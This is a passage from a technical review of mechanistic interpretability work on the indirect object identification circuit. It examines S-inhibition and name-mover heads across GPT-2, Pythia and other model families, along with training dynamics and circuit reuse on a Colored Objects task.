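On these prompts, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as to S2. Wang and colleagues did not take the analysis further and say they don't fully understand the mechanism.

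### What a divided signal would do

When an S-inhibition head attends to the second occurrence of both names, its output mixes information from the two positions. The part from S2 should steer the name movers away from "John", and the part from the second "Mary" should steer them away from "Mary". The two parts oppose each other in the name movers' queries.

The formula fitted to the six counterfactual datasets gives a rough idea of how uneven the mixture is. With the missing constant added, and with both signals scaled by a net strength n, it becomes

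logit difference ≈ 0.28 + 3.30 · n

where n is 1 for the ordinary signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for a fully reversed one. The observed 1.23 corresponds to an n of about 0.29. If the two repeats send equally strong and exactly opposite signals, and a share p of the signal comes from S2, then n = p − (1 − p), so p is about 0.64. A split of 64 to 36 in favour of S2 would therefore be enough to explain the result.

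This is only an estimate, since it leaves out the second "Mary" as a possible target for the name movers and applies a formula from ordinary sentences to longer ones. But it suggests that the effect could plausibly be this large without any change in how the name movers respond to their queries. It also makes a testable prediction that logit differences should be lower in sentences where the S-inhibition heads attend more to the second "Mary".

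### Why the isolated circuit does better than the model

A 2024 study used two similar types of prompt. In DoubleIO prompts, a clause such as "Mary was happy" comes before "John gave a drink to". In TripleIO prompts, the IO name occurs three times. The known heads largely kept their roles. Surprisingly, the 26-head circuit, run with all other heads knocked out, did better than the whole model. The study attributed this to what it called "S2 hacking".

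The reason is that researchers isolate the circuit by keeping each head's output only at certain tokens. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) lists these tokens for all 26 heads. The duplicate-token and induction heads keep their outputs at S2, the previous-token heads at the token after S1, and the rest at END. Everywhere else, researchers replace the heads' outputs with the usual averages over sentences with three random names.

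On a DoubleIO prompt, the duplicate-token and induction heads would normally mark the second "Mary" as a repeat. The isolated circuit replaces their outputs at that position with averages over a set of sentences, which removes the mark if no name repeats in those sentences. Their outputs at S2, the second "John", are intact. The S-inhibition heads then attend mostly to S2, the only repeat still marked, and the signal they add to the name movers' queries reduces attention to "John" but reduces attention to "Mary" little or not at all.

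The experimenter has in effect built into the circuit which repeat matters. The circuit's good performance shows that the later heads can still find "Mary" when they get a clean signal, but not how the full model selects between the repeats. A fairer version of the circuit would keep the duplicate-token and induction heads at both second mentions, and the previous-token heads after both first mentions. It would probably perform worse than the original circuit on DoubleIO prompts, and closer to the full model's level.

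### A repeated name inside a place name

An informal experiment from 2026 put the second mention of IO in the name of a park. It compared prompts like "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with prompts that replaced the second "Mary" with a neutral word, as in "Cedar Park". Over 128 matched pairs, the extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by 0.23 on average, a tenth of the drop that Wang and colleagues found. The share of prompts on which the model preferred IO fell from 95.4 to 94.5 percent, a difference of about one prompt.

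The average change was small, but the change varied a lot between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.84. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, the extra mention would have helped the model in about four pairs out of ten.

The duplicate-token heads detected the repeated name. Their attention from the "Mary" in "Mary Park" back to the first "Mary" averaged between 0.53 and 0.57, about as high as for a repeated subject, and was almost zero in the control prompts. The S-inhibition heads still attended mostly to S2, although two of them shifted noticeably towards the extra mention. Another did not change at all.

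So marking a name as a repeat isn't enough to suppress it. The S-inhibition heads also have to attend to the marked position, and they evidently don't treat all repeats alike. Wang and colleagues say they don't understand these heads' attention patterns.

By the formula above, the extra mention has to supply only 3 or 4 percent of the signal to produce a drop of 0.23. If the two heads shifted by more than that, the "Mary" in a park name may also produce a weaker signal than one that is the subject of a sentence. The experiment included no patching, so its results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

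### Why the two effects differ so much

The most obvious difference is grammatical. In Wang and colleagues' prompts, the second "Mary" is a person and the subject of her own sentence, as "John" is of the last one, whereas in "Mary Park" the name is part of a place name. A head that selects for the most recent subject, or just for a recent mention of a person, would attend more to the first kind of repeat than to the second.

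The comparisons also differ, because the park experiment changed only one word, while Wang and colleagues added a whole sentence. Their control sentence wasn't neutral, since another "John" gives the S-inhibition heads one more place to read the signal against "John". This benefit may have hidden some harm from adding a sentence. Testing a middle sentence with no name, such as "It was a good day", would show how much of the 2.32 drop is due to "Mary". Most of it probably is, since the control scored slightly above the ordinary prompts.

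Running both kinds of repeat on the same template would help. "John and Mary went to the park. Mary had a good day. John gave a drink to" could be compared with "John and Mary went to the park. Mary Park had a good day. John gave a drink to", although the second prompt is odd, and with versions that have a third name in the same slot. If grammar matters most, the S-inhibition heads should attend less to "Mary" in "Mary Park", even though the name is in the same position.

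### Errors when only one name is repeated

GPT-2 small occasionally picks the subject on ordinary prompts too. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* ran the model on every combination of names, places and objects in the templates with the subject first, about 9 million prompts, and the model picked the subject in 1.348 percent of them. The paper also reports that the model failed in a large portion of the cases where the subject was "Lisa" and the IO was "Katie".

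These errors are useful here because the cue is intact. Only the subject's name is repeated, so a wrong answer must have another cause. Zhang and colleagues looked for that cause in GPT-2 small. The model made 225 errors on a test set of 26,000 prompts, and the published 26-head circuit reproduced only 32 of them. The circuit gave the right answer on most of the others, so those errors depended on something it leaves out.

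They searched for the missing parts by making 63 additions to the circuit, each a head at a particular token. The extended circuit reproduced 169 of the 225 errors, while its agreement with the model on correct prompts fell only from 99.34 to 98.93 percent. Random extensions of similar structure reproduced at most 41 percent of the errors. Shifting the published circuit's scores towards the subject reproduced about 20 percent, so the additions supplied information about individual prompts and not just a general bias.

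For the 137 newly reproduced errors, Zhang and colleagues then isolated the part of the S-inhibition output that comes from attending to S2. They patched the extended circuit's version of it into the queries of the published circuit's name movers, including the negative and backup ones, and left the keys and values unchanged. This patch alone made the published circuit choose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

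In these prompts, the name movers clearly respond to the signal that the S-inhibition heads put in their queries, but that signal is wrong.

The object being given contributed to the error. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read at the object with what they would have read had it been "snack", leaving the prompt and the attention unchanged. This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' outputs at their original values, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared, so most of the object's influence passed through the S-inhibition heads. It is unknown why "bone" has this effect.

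There was also a fault on the key side. Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the IO name, and patching the resulting keys at IO into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Because 120 and 35 total more than 137, at least 18 errors could be produced either way. In one example the correct name was again "Katie", but "Vanessa" scored higher. Such key-side effects might explain why errors are so common with some names, though nobody seems to have checked this for "Lisa" and "Katie".

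The 137 prompts are a selected group. Zhang and colleagues chose the additions because they reproduced errors, and 56 of the 225 remained unexplained. The 120 successes show that a bad query signal often causes ordinary errors, but not that it causes nearly all of them.

### An audit that measures something else

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, report a much higher failure rate. GPT-2 small got 79.7 percent of their 300 IOI prompts right. They let the model continue the text and counted a success only if the first word was the IO name, so a continuation such as "the" counted as a failure. They consider their result consistent with the 99.3 percent reported by Wang and colleagues, who compared only the two names.

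Most of the failures were on prompts with the object "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts and on 19 of the other 255. In each of four other random samples of prompts, it failed on at least 75 percent of the prompts with "the keys".

They also decomposed the residual stream with a sparse autoencoder. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", and it was active almost only on the prompts with "the keys". When they removed it, accuracy on those prompts fell from 6.7 to 4.4 percent. In the other four samples, a different feature was most strongly associated with failure.

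The audit provides little evidence about the query signal. It doesn't report how often "John" scored higher than "Mary", and it reads the residual stream just before layer 8, where heads 8.6 and 8.10 have not yet written anything. But it is a reason to be cautious about averaging over objects, which can hide very large differences. Scoring the "keys" prompts by logit difference would show whether the choice between the names is affected. If it is, one could repeat the patching experiment from Zhang and colleagues on those prompts.

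### Is the link broken, or only its input?

In ordinary errors, the patching results suggest that the name-mover heads receive a bad input. The evidence is less direct for prompts in which both names are repeated. The S-inhibition heads attend to both repeats, a mixed signal of plausible size would produce the observed drop, and the isolated circuit does well once the second repeat of IO is no longer marked. This is consistent with the name-mover heads responding normally to a signal from the S-inhibition heads that is partly wrong.

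The name movers could still contribute to the problem themselves. Unlike the keys at the first mentions, the key at the second "Mary" can mark the name as a repeat, and a name mover might attend less to it for that reason. It could still attend to the first "Mary", whose key is the same as on an ordinary prompt.

One patch would distinguish the two explanations. It would replace the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads at END on a prompt with the middle sentence "Mary was tired" with their outputs on the control prompt, where the middle sentence is "John was tired". Both prompts have the same length and the same order of names in the first sentence. If the S-inhibition heads' outputs are the only cause of the low logit difference, the patch should raise it from about 1.2 to nearly 3.6. If it stays low, the cause is in the name movers or in some route that bypasses the S-inhibition heads.

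## Repeating the test in larger GPT-2 models and in Pythia

GPT-2 medium also has a head 9.9, but Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) that it is an induction head. The heads in a transformer layer share the same design and acquire their roles in training, so a head's number has no meaning outside one trained model. Dahiya and Blondin's *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that a different head did the most to suppress the repeated name in each of two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers had trained independently.

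Even within one model, a head can change jobs during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that head 4.6 of Pythia-160M began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. (Pythia is a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, which released 154 checkpoints of each model.)

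Relative depth isn't a reliable way to find S-inhibition heads either. In GPT-2 small, they are in layers 7 and 8 of 12. In GPT-2 medium, they are in layers 12 and 13 of 24. The same relative depth as in GPT-2 small would be layers 14 to 17, which contain four of GPT-2 medium's main name movers.

Finding the same link in another model requires matching heads by their causal effects. One first finds the heads that copy names to the output, then patches earlier heads into their queries, and checks that the earlier heads with the largest effects normally move the name-copying heads' attention from S1 to IO. Attention from END to S2 is a useful hint but not enough, because some heads attend to S2 and then lower the subject's score directly at the output.

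### GPT-2 medium

Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium. As in GPT-2 small, only a few heads directly influenced the output. Not all of them attended to the two names, however, so they seemed less regular than the name movers in the smaller model.

Merullo and colleagues then traced the circuit in full. On their 1,000 sentences, the model always gave the IO name a higher score than the subject's name. They patched each earlier head into the queries of 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4 and 19.15. The heads that stood out were 12.3, 13.4 and a third, which they call 13.14 where they describe the patching and plot its results, but 13.13 where they describe the later interventions and plot what the heads attend to.

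The second number seems more likely, because Merullo and colleagues examined and plotted head 13.13 individually, and their interventions on it and the other two heads together had the predicted effect. This is only an inference, but the code is public, and repeating the patching for the 16 heads of layer 13 would show which number is correct.

The choice of name movers is also slightly inconsistent. Merullo and colleagues patched the queries of five name movers but left out head 18.5, which they describe elsewhere in the paper as a major name mover for IOI. This probably matters little, because they tried different subsets and saw no noticeable difference.

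To trace the circuit back another step, they patched into the values of the three inhibition heads and found induction and duplicate-token heads, so the whole chain from GPT-2 small reappears.

Their counterfactual prompt swapped the subject instead of using three random names, so the test could have missed a head that signals only that some name occurs twice. The test also doesn't separate the position signal from the token signal, so it doesn't show whether GPT-2 medium relies mainly on position, as GPT-2 small does.

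Patching into the queries was especially important for head 12.3. This head lowers the score of the name it attends to, so it also has a slight direct effect on the subject's score. The other two heads don't show this pattern. Activation patching would have mixed 12.3's direct effect with its steering of the name movers.

### A negative name mover that helps

In GPT-2 medium, the head with the largest direct effect on the logit difference is head 19.1, a negative name mover. Negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name, but head 19.1 attends to S2, so it lowers the score of the subject's name.

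Head 19.1 acts directly on the model's output, not through the name movers' queries. It couldn't steer most of the name movers anyway, because 14.14, 15.14, 16.15 and 17.4 are all in earlier layers. Someone relying on an attention plot alone could easily mistake it for an S-inhibition head, since it attends from END to S2 and its output favours the IO name.

Merullo and colleagues also patched into the query of 19.1 and found that it depends on a mostly different set of heads, chiefly 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9. Heads 16.0 and 18.2 have no obvious attention pattern. The researchers describe 18.9 only as tending to attend to colour words, which come from the paper's other task, so its contribution to IOI is unclear.

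Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 medium controls the name movers and the negative name mover through separate subspaces, which would let it direct the name movers to IO and the negative name mover to S2 at the same time. In GPT-2 small, both kinds of head attend to IO. They think the separation may appear as models get larger, but two models are too few to establish that.

Tigges and colleagues found something similar in Pythia, where "copy suppression" heads help on IOI by lowering the subject's score. These heads lower the scores of words that the model is already likely to predict. The researchers explain that both names already have high scores when these heads act, and that the heads lower the score of the more repeated one. In Pythia-160M, as in GPT-2 medium, the name movers use the S-inhibition signal, but the heads that suppress names do not.

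The same explanation may not fit 19.1. If this head responded to names that the model already favours, we would expect the name movers to be among the main influences on its query, since they write those names at END. But none of the three heads listed is a known name mover.

### GPT-2 large and XL

Merullo and colleagues then examined GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers of 20 heads, and GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25. For each model, they listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output in IOI, and did the same for Colored Objects, a task in which the model names the colour of an object from a list.

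In GPT-2 large, the two lists share five heads (21.8, 22.0, 23.13, 26.14 and 27.17), all of them name movers. Two random sets of ten heads out of 720 would share 0.14 on average. The true baseline is somewhat higher because heads that write the answer tend to be in later layers, but five is still far more than we would expect by chance.

In GPT-2 XL, the IOI and Colored Objects lists have no head in common. Nine of the ten IOI heads are in layers 35 to 42, and eight of the ten Colored Objects heads are in layers 21 to 33. Several of the IOI heads still behave the same way on both tasks. Heads 35.17, 36.17, 38.12 and 39.4 copy what they attend to, and 39.9 is a negative name mover. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to reach the same result, so two tasks are less likely to depend on the same heads.

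These counts give no evidence about the query link, because in both models Merullo and colleagues patched only the paths from heads to the output. That method finds the heads that write the answer but not the heads that determine where those heads attend. GPT-2 XL may have S-inhibition heads like those in GPT-2 small, or its name movers may get their information from somewhere else, and the two lists would be the same in either case.

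Nobody seems to have published the missing step for either model. It wouldn't take much compute. The four known name movers in GPT-2 XL are in layers 35 to 39, so 975 heads come before the last of them. With two runs per sender, the sweep takes about 1,950 runs for each batch of sentences. Choosing the receivers is harder. If the model has many name movers and the experimenter patches the queries of only four, the rest will keep copying the right name and the effect will look small.

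### The link in trained Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues did test the link at several sizes, from Pythia-160M to Pythia-2.8B, which has almost twice as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. They compared the effect of the S-inhibition heads with that of all the heads that could influence the name movers:

share = (effect of patching the S-inhibition heads into the name movers) / (effect of patching all earlier heads into the name movers)

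The effects are changes in the logit difference. The shares were generally above 50 percent and stayed fairly stable for the rest of training once the circuit had formed. Individual heads gained and lost their roles during that time, so the link between the two kinds of head can persist even when the heads themselves change.

A share doesn't show how strong the link is in absolute terms. If all earlier heads together change the logit difference by 2.0 through the name movers, and the S-inhibition heads change it by 1.2, the share is 60 percent. The share would also be 60 percent if the two effects were 0.2 and 0.12.

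Tigges and colleagues counted a head as an S-inhibition head only if removing its position information while keeping its token information lowered the logit difference and shifted the name movers' attention from IO to the subject. This test is demanding and appropriate, but because they used the attention shift to choose the heads, it isn't a separate finding about them. Their IOI dataset was also small, at 70 sentences.

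In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues looked for a single link in Pythia-160M and found that inhibition head 6.6 influences name mover 9.5. As in GPT-2 small, one component of the inhibition head, 6.6.2, carries most of the signal. Because Pythia uses rotary position embeddings, the simple composition score can't be used for queries, but it still works for values, and it showed strong value composition between induction head 4.11 and 6.6.2. This fits with what Tigges and colleagues observed, that the circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads, unlike the circuits in the larger Pythia models.

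The published lists of important heads in Pythia-160M overlap very little. Haklay and colleagues reproduce the name movers that Tigges and colleagues identified, which do not include 9.5. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), a comparison of circuits in the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, lists the five heads that contribute most to IOI, and they include neither 6.6 nor any of these name movers.

| Source | What the heads are | Heads in Pythia-160M |
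|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | Inhibition head and the name mover it influences | 6.6 and 9.5 |
| Tigges and colleagues | Name movers | 8.2, 8.10, 9.4, 10.7 |
| *Architecture, Not Scale* | Top five contributors to IOI | 8.9, 7.11, 3.3, 1.6, 11.3 |
| Dahiya and Blondin | Head whose replacement lowers the logit difference most | 8.9 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. A head's total contribution includes every route to the answer, so a head can rank near the top without affecting the name movers' queries. Head 8.9 may be an example. It places 93 percent of its attention from END on S2, and its output points strongly against the subject's name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced its output with an average, the logit difference fell from 3.79 to 1.13.

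This makes 8.9 look more like head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium than like an S-inhibition head. It might do both jobs, since these figures don't rule out an effect on the queries of 9.4, 9.5 and 10.7. It can't steer 8.2 or 8.10, because they are in the same layer.

It is harder to explain why the two teams found different name movers, since both used path patching. Patching head 6.6 separately into the queries of each of the five candidates would show whether it affects only head 9.5.

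### How suppression develops during training

Researchers can use Pythia's checkpoints to track how the circuit forms during training. *Detection Without Suppression*, presented at ICML in 2026, followed 15 training runs across two model families and three sizes, including nine that varied the random seed, the data order or the starting weights. In every run, the model preferred the repeated name for a period, so its accuracy in choosing between the two names fell below 50 percent before recovering.

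During this dip, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) identified from the residual vector at S2 whether the name was a repeat with 99 percent accuracy, but the model predicted the right name only 41 percent of the time. Information about the repetition was therefore present before the model could use it to avoid the repeated name.

The probe's 99 percent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the same kind of probe reached about 89 percent on a model with random weights. Dahiya and Blondin also found that removing such a direction at the low point reduced the model's accuracy from 32 percent to 23 percent at the strongest setting, so the direction was not what made the model choose the wrong name.

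Patching gives better evidence of the change. *Detection Without Suppression* replaced the activation at S2 with one from a prompt in which the name isn't repeated. This raised the logit difference by 0.94 during the dip and lowered it by 4.13 after recovery. Dahiya and Blondin report almost the same figures for Pythia-160M (0.953 and 4.123), so the two papers probably shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

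The earlier paper adds a control in which the same patch at another position changed the logit difference by exactly 0.000. If that position comes before S2, this result is guaranteed, because the two prompts are still identical there and the patch replaces a vector with itself. Dahiya and Blondin used a better control, replacing the activations at other positions with random vectors. These replacements had large effects, but only the effect at S2 changed sign during training.

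They trace the wrong preference to heads that copy the repeated name. In Pythia-160M, they selected 21 heads at the low point, after 2,000 training steps, and replaced their outputs at END with averages over sentences without a repeated name. This raised the logit difference by 0.80. To check that the heads copy the name, they changed only the values these heads read at S1, replacing them with those of another name. The original name's score fell by 2.0 and the substitute's rose by 2.3.

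A name mover without an S-inhibition signal would behave much like this. If it attended equally to every mention of a name, two thirds of its attention would go to the subject, which appears twice while the IO name appears once, and it would mostly copy the wrong name.

The list of 21 heads supports this reading. It includes 8.2 and 10.7, which Tigges and colleagues identify as name movers in the trained model. Dahiya and Blondin report that the heads as a group later became helpful, as expected if they kept copying but began to attend to the right name. More surprisingly, the list also includes 6.6, the inhibition head from *Talking Heads*. Its output at END apparently favoured the wrong name before the head began to carry the inhibition signal.

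To test the steering more directly, Merullo and colleagues added component 6.6.2 from the fully trained model to head 6.6 at earlier checkpoints. Adding the component strengthened the inhibition, and subtracting it weakened the inhibition. The name mover could therefore respond to a stronger signal than the early head supplied.

Dahiya and Blondin did a similar experiment with head 8.9. At the low point, the head placed less than 1 percent of its attention on S2, but 1,000 steps later it placed 85 percent there. When they copied only the head's final weights into the model at the low point, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, 35 percent of the way to its final value. Doing the same with the corresponding heads in the 410M and 1B models closed 68 and 41 percent of the gap.

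One new head can reverse the model's preference, but these results don't show that it does so through the name movers' queries. If 8.9 mainly lowers the subject's score at the output, the experiment shows when direct suppression develops but gives little evidence about when steering does. The heads that *Detection Without Suppression* calls "S-inhibition heads" eventually contribute 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers. That ratio measures the heads' total effect, so it doesn't isolate their effect through the queries either. It may also understate the name movers' contribution if backup heads replace them, as happens in GPT-2 small.

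The dip also occurs in larger models. After 2,000 training steps, accuracy fell to 32 percent in Pythia-6.9B and 42 percent in Pythia-12B. Patching S2 helped at that point but hurt at the end of training. These patches act one stage before the S-inhibition heads, so for models above 2.8B they show that information at S2 matters, but not how it reaches the name movers.

### Models from other families

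*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) searched for IOI heads by their attention patterns in three models with about a billion active parameters, then ablated the heads it found. In one model, removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points, while removing the heads that looked like name movers raised it by 7. The paper concludes that these heads correlate with the behaviour but do not cause it.

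That conclusion may be premature, because backup heads may have taken over, as they do in GPT-2 small. When *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* ablated the early and late heads together, the model came to prefer the subject, and the paper takes this as a sign that the late heads can drive the prediction too. The result is still a good reason not to identify name movers by attention alone.

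The other two models differ from the first and from each other. In OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the important heads are in late layers and attend to the subject. They could be S-inhibition heads or heads that lower the subject's score directly, and ablating them doesn't show which. In OLMoE, a related model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the name movers determine which word gets the highest score, and the S-inhibition heads mainly affect the size of its lead.

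Qwen2.5 models raise a different difficulty because they use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. *Architecture, Not Scale* reports that this makes circuits much more concentrated than in Pythia. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top five IOI heads are heads 0.6 to 0.10, which are adjacent in the first layer. But the experiment ablated shared keys and values, which disables a whole group of heads, so the five entries may reflect a single ablation.

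Each head in such a model still has its own query, so an experimenter can patch the queries of individual name movers, just as in GPT-2, without disturbing the other heads in the group.

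## The same heads in other tasks

IOI sentences are a tiny part of GPT-2's training text, so the heads that solve the task presumably have a more general use. Merullo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 medium by finding the heads involved in a second task, Colored Objects, and comparing them with the IOI heads.

### Colored Objects

The task comes from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests for language models. Each prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one, as in "On the table, there is a green cup, a black pen, and a red bowl. What color is the pen?" A solved question of the same kind comes first to show that the answer should be a colour. The 1,000 prompts use 17 objects and eight colours.

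GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours in the test question, but it chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time. Guessing among the three would give 33 percent.

Both tasks require the model to pick one of several candidates from the prompt and copy it. The repeated name in IOI is the wrong answer, while the repeated word in Colored Objects ("pen") indicates the right one.

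Merullo and colleagues patched between prompts that differed only in which object the question asked about. Several mover heads from IOI reappeared. Heads 15.14 and 16.15 accounted for 28 and 13 percent of the logit difference, and 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 also contributed. These heads attend to the colour words and copy them.

Patching into the movers' queries, however, revealed different heads from those in IOI. Heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, and to a lesser extent 13.3, attend from END to the question, mostly to the object's name and the word "color". Merullo and colleagues call them content gatherer heads. Their signal is positive because it steers the movers toward the colour to copy rather than away from those to avoid. The content gatherers depend on induction heads such as 9.3 and duplicate-token heads such as 6.4, which connect the second "pen" to the first.

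When the researchers blocked the content gatherers' attention from END to the question, accuracy fell to 35 percent, or roughly chance. The same block on three randomly chosen heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9 percent on average. Blocking attention to the object's name alone also lowered accuracy to about chance. Blocking attention to "color" alone did not lower accuracy, possibly because the solved question already shows that the answer is a colour.

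So the mover heads receive their instructions through their queries in both tasks, but from different heads.

### What the 78 percent overlap counts

Merullo and colleagues report that the IOI and Colored Objects circuits overlap by 78 percent. If we count the top 2 percent of heads by importance, 32 heads belong to at least one of the circuits and 25 belong to both. Of the other seven, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover 19.1 belong only to the IOI circuit, and the three main content gatherers belong only to the Colored Objects circuit.

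The shared heads are mainly those that detect the repetition and the mover heads, which copy the answer. The seven heads that differ include the inhibition heads, which write into the movers' queries. The overlap in GPT-2 medium can therefore be as high as 78 percent even though the link between inhibition heads and mover heads contributes nothing useful to the second task.

The overlap is still far above chance. The counts imply 29 heads for IOI and 28 for Colored Objects. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two heads, or 4 percent of their union.

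The exact count is hard to reconstruct. Two percent of 384 heads is about eight, and the paper describes three stages of patching for each task. That gives at most 24 heads per task, fewer than the 25 the tasks supposedly share. The count may include another stage, or the threshold may not work as described. Running the public code should settle this.

For comparison, Merullo and colleagues traced two tasks that they expected to have less in common with IOI. In the greater-than task, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the world capitals task, it completes prompts such as "The capital of France is". The greater-than circuit shares 3 of its 18 components (16.7 percent) with the IOI circuit, and the capitals circuit shares 4 of its 16 (25 percent).

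These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 78 percent because their denominator is the size of one circuit, including its MLPs, whereas the denominator for the 78 percent is the size of the union of two sets of heads. Nine of the components in each comparison circuit are MLPs. The table shows the overlaps with IOI, recalculated from the published lists.

| Task | Heads shared with IOI | Share of the task's heads and MLPs | Share of the task's heads | Share of the union of heads |
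|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored Objects | 25 | – | 89% | 78% |
| World capitals | 4 | 25% | 57% | 13% |
| Greater-than | 3 | 17% | 33% | 9% |

Colored Objects has the largest overlap with IOI on every measure available for it, but how much larger depends heavily on the denominator. The heads that world capitals shares with IOI make up more than half of the capitals circuit but about an eighth of the union of the two circuits. Dividing by the union also lowers the overlap when circuits differ in size. Even if all seven capitals heads belonged to the IOI circuit, they would make up only 24 percent of the union.

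The measured overlap between circuits also depends on which heads are counted. Merullo and colleagues count mover head 14.14 as shared between greater-than and Colored Objects but not between greater-than and IOI, although it is one of the five IOI movers whose queries they patched. Including it would raise the overlap between greater-than and IOI from 17 to 22 percent. Heads 15.14 and 17.4, both movers in IOI, also contribute more weakly to the capitals task. Adding them to that circuit would raise the shared fraction of its heads from four in seven to six in nine.

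A looser threshold had a similar effect in *K-MSHC* (2025), which looks for small sets of attention heads that are sufficient for a task. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the heads for a grammar task and an arithmetic task overlapped by about 20 percent when the sets included weaker heads, but the strongest heads hardly overlapped.

Merullo and colleagues also chose Colored Objects because it already seemed to need a strategy similar to IOI's, so the overlap for a typical pair of tasks is probably much lower than 78 percent. In explaining their choice, they mention preliminary work that found virtually no overlap between IOI and the other two tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the 17 and 25 percent they report elsewhere in the paper.

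### Shared heads and shared algorithms

A large overlap could also arise because many tasks need the same components, whatever algorithm the model uses for each task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this possibility in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on six tasks, including IOI, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used two automated methods to find the heads and MLPs that mattered most for each task.

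One of the two methods found circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 0.56 on average, measured as a share of their union. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task nearly as much as disabling the task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one method and 5.4 for the other.

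Li and Subramani cite the 78 percent result among studies that treat shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. But their own overlaps come largely from MLPs, which the 78 percent figure excludes. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLPs. In the Gemma models, which have only 26 MLPs each, the IOI circuit was identical to the circuit for evaluating logical expressions. That match would be very surprising if the circuits described how the model does each task, but less surprising if they mostly list MLPs that the model always needs.

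In Llama-3.2-3B, head 15.18 is one of the three heads common to all six tasks. From the last token, it placed 47 percent of its attention on the names in IOI, 34 percent on the digits in addition problems, and 47 percent on the true and false values in logical expressions. A head this general can appear in many circuits without the tasks having much else in common. The mover heads in GPT-2 medium may be similarly general, so two tasks sharing them is weak evidence that the tasks also share the steps that choose what to copy.

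*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reasonably concludes from the comparison of IOI and Colored Objects that heads can be reused across tasks, but that researchers should not assume either outcome in a new setting.

### What the inhibition heads do on Colored Objects

The inhibition heads are active on Colored Objects, but they don't help. When Merullo and colleagues patched them into the movers' queries, the logit difference improved by 1 to 3 percent, so their normal output was slightly harmful.

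Head 12.3 attended to the colours in the test question and to the answer of the solved question. None of the test colours had occurred earlier in that question, so the head doesn't need a repeated word to attend to something. It attended no more to the wrong colours than to the right one, so its signal was of little use in choosing between them. The negative mover 19.1 placed most of its attention on the first token and typically less than 5 percent on the colours.

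The two prompts in each pair differ only in which object the question asks about, so patching the inhibition heads would have had no effect if their output were the same for every question. Since patching improved the result, the heads apparently carried a little information about the object in question, and it pushed the movers the wrong way. A possible reason is that these heads normally steer the movers away from whatever is repeated, while in this task the repeated object marks the right answer. The effect is small, though, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

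Merullo and colleagues offer another explanation, that the information about which object is in question arrives too late. The content gatherers are mainly in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. Head 12.3 can read the output of 11.6 and 11.7 but not that of 12.15, which is in the same layer. They suggest that a deeper model might do better, either because the information would be complete in time or because later layers would contain more inhibition heads.

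### Making the heads attend to the wrong colours

To test whether the link could work on this task, Merullo and colleagues gave the inhibition heads the input they seemed to lack. At END, they forced each of the three heads to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours. They did the same with head 19.1, both alone and together with the inhibition heads.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
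|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| 19.1 only | 78.1% |
| The three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

Intervening on all four heads corrected 441 of the model's 504 errors and introduced no new ones. The gains from the two separate interventions add up to about 60 percentage points, more than the 50 available, so many errors must be correctable by either one alone.

Head 19.1 acts directly on the output, so forcing it to attend to the two wrong answers lowers their scores. This result is not evidence about the movers' queries. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative, because Merullo and colleagues judge the direct effect of head 12.3 on the output too small to explain the improvement.

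The movers' attention changed as expected from the IOI circuit. On the 496 prompts the model already got right, attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percent on average, while attention to the right colour rose by 2.7 percent. If these are percentage points, some attention must have moved to other tokens.

The intervention roughly tripled the movers' direct contribution to the answer. Among all the heads that the researchers had not altered, those with the largest original direct effect on the answer generally increased their contribution the most (rank correlation 0.69). We would expect this if the inhibition signal acted through the movers and not through unrelated parts of the model.

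The experiment is good evidence that the link between the inhibition heads and the movers isn't limited to names or IOI's sentence patterns. Given a suitable input, the inhibition heads can steer the movers between colours in a question-and-answer format.

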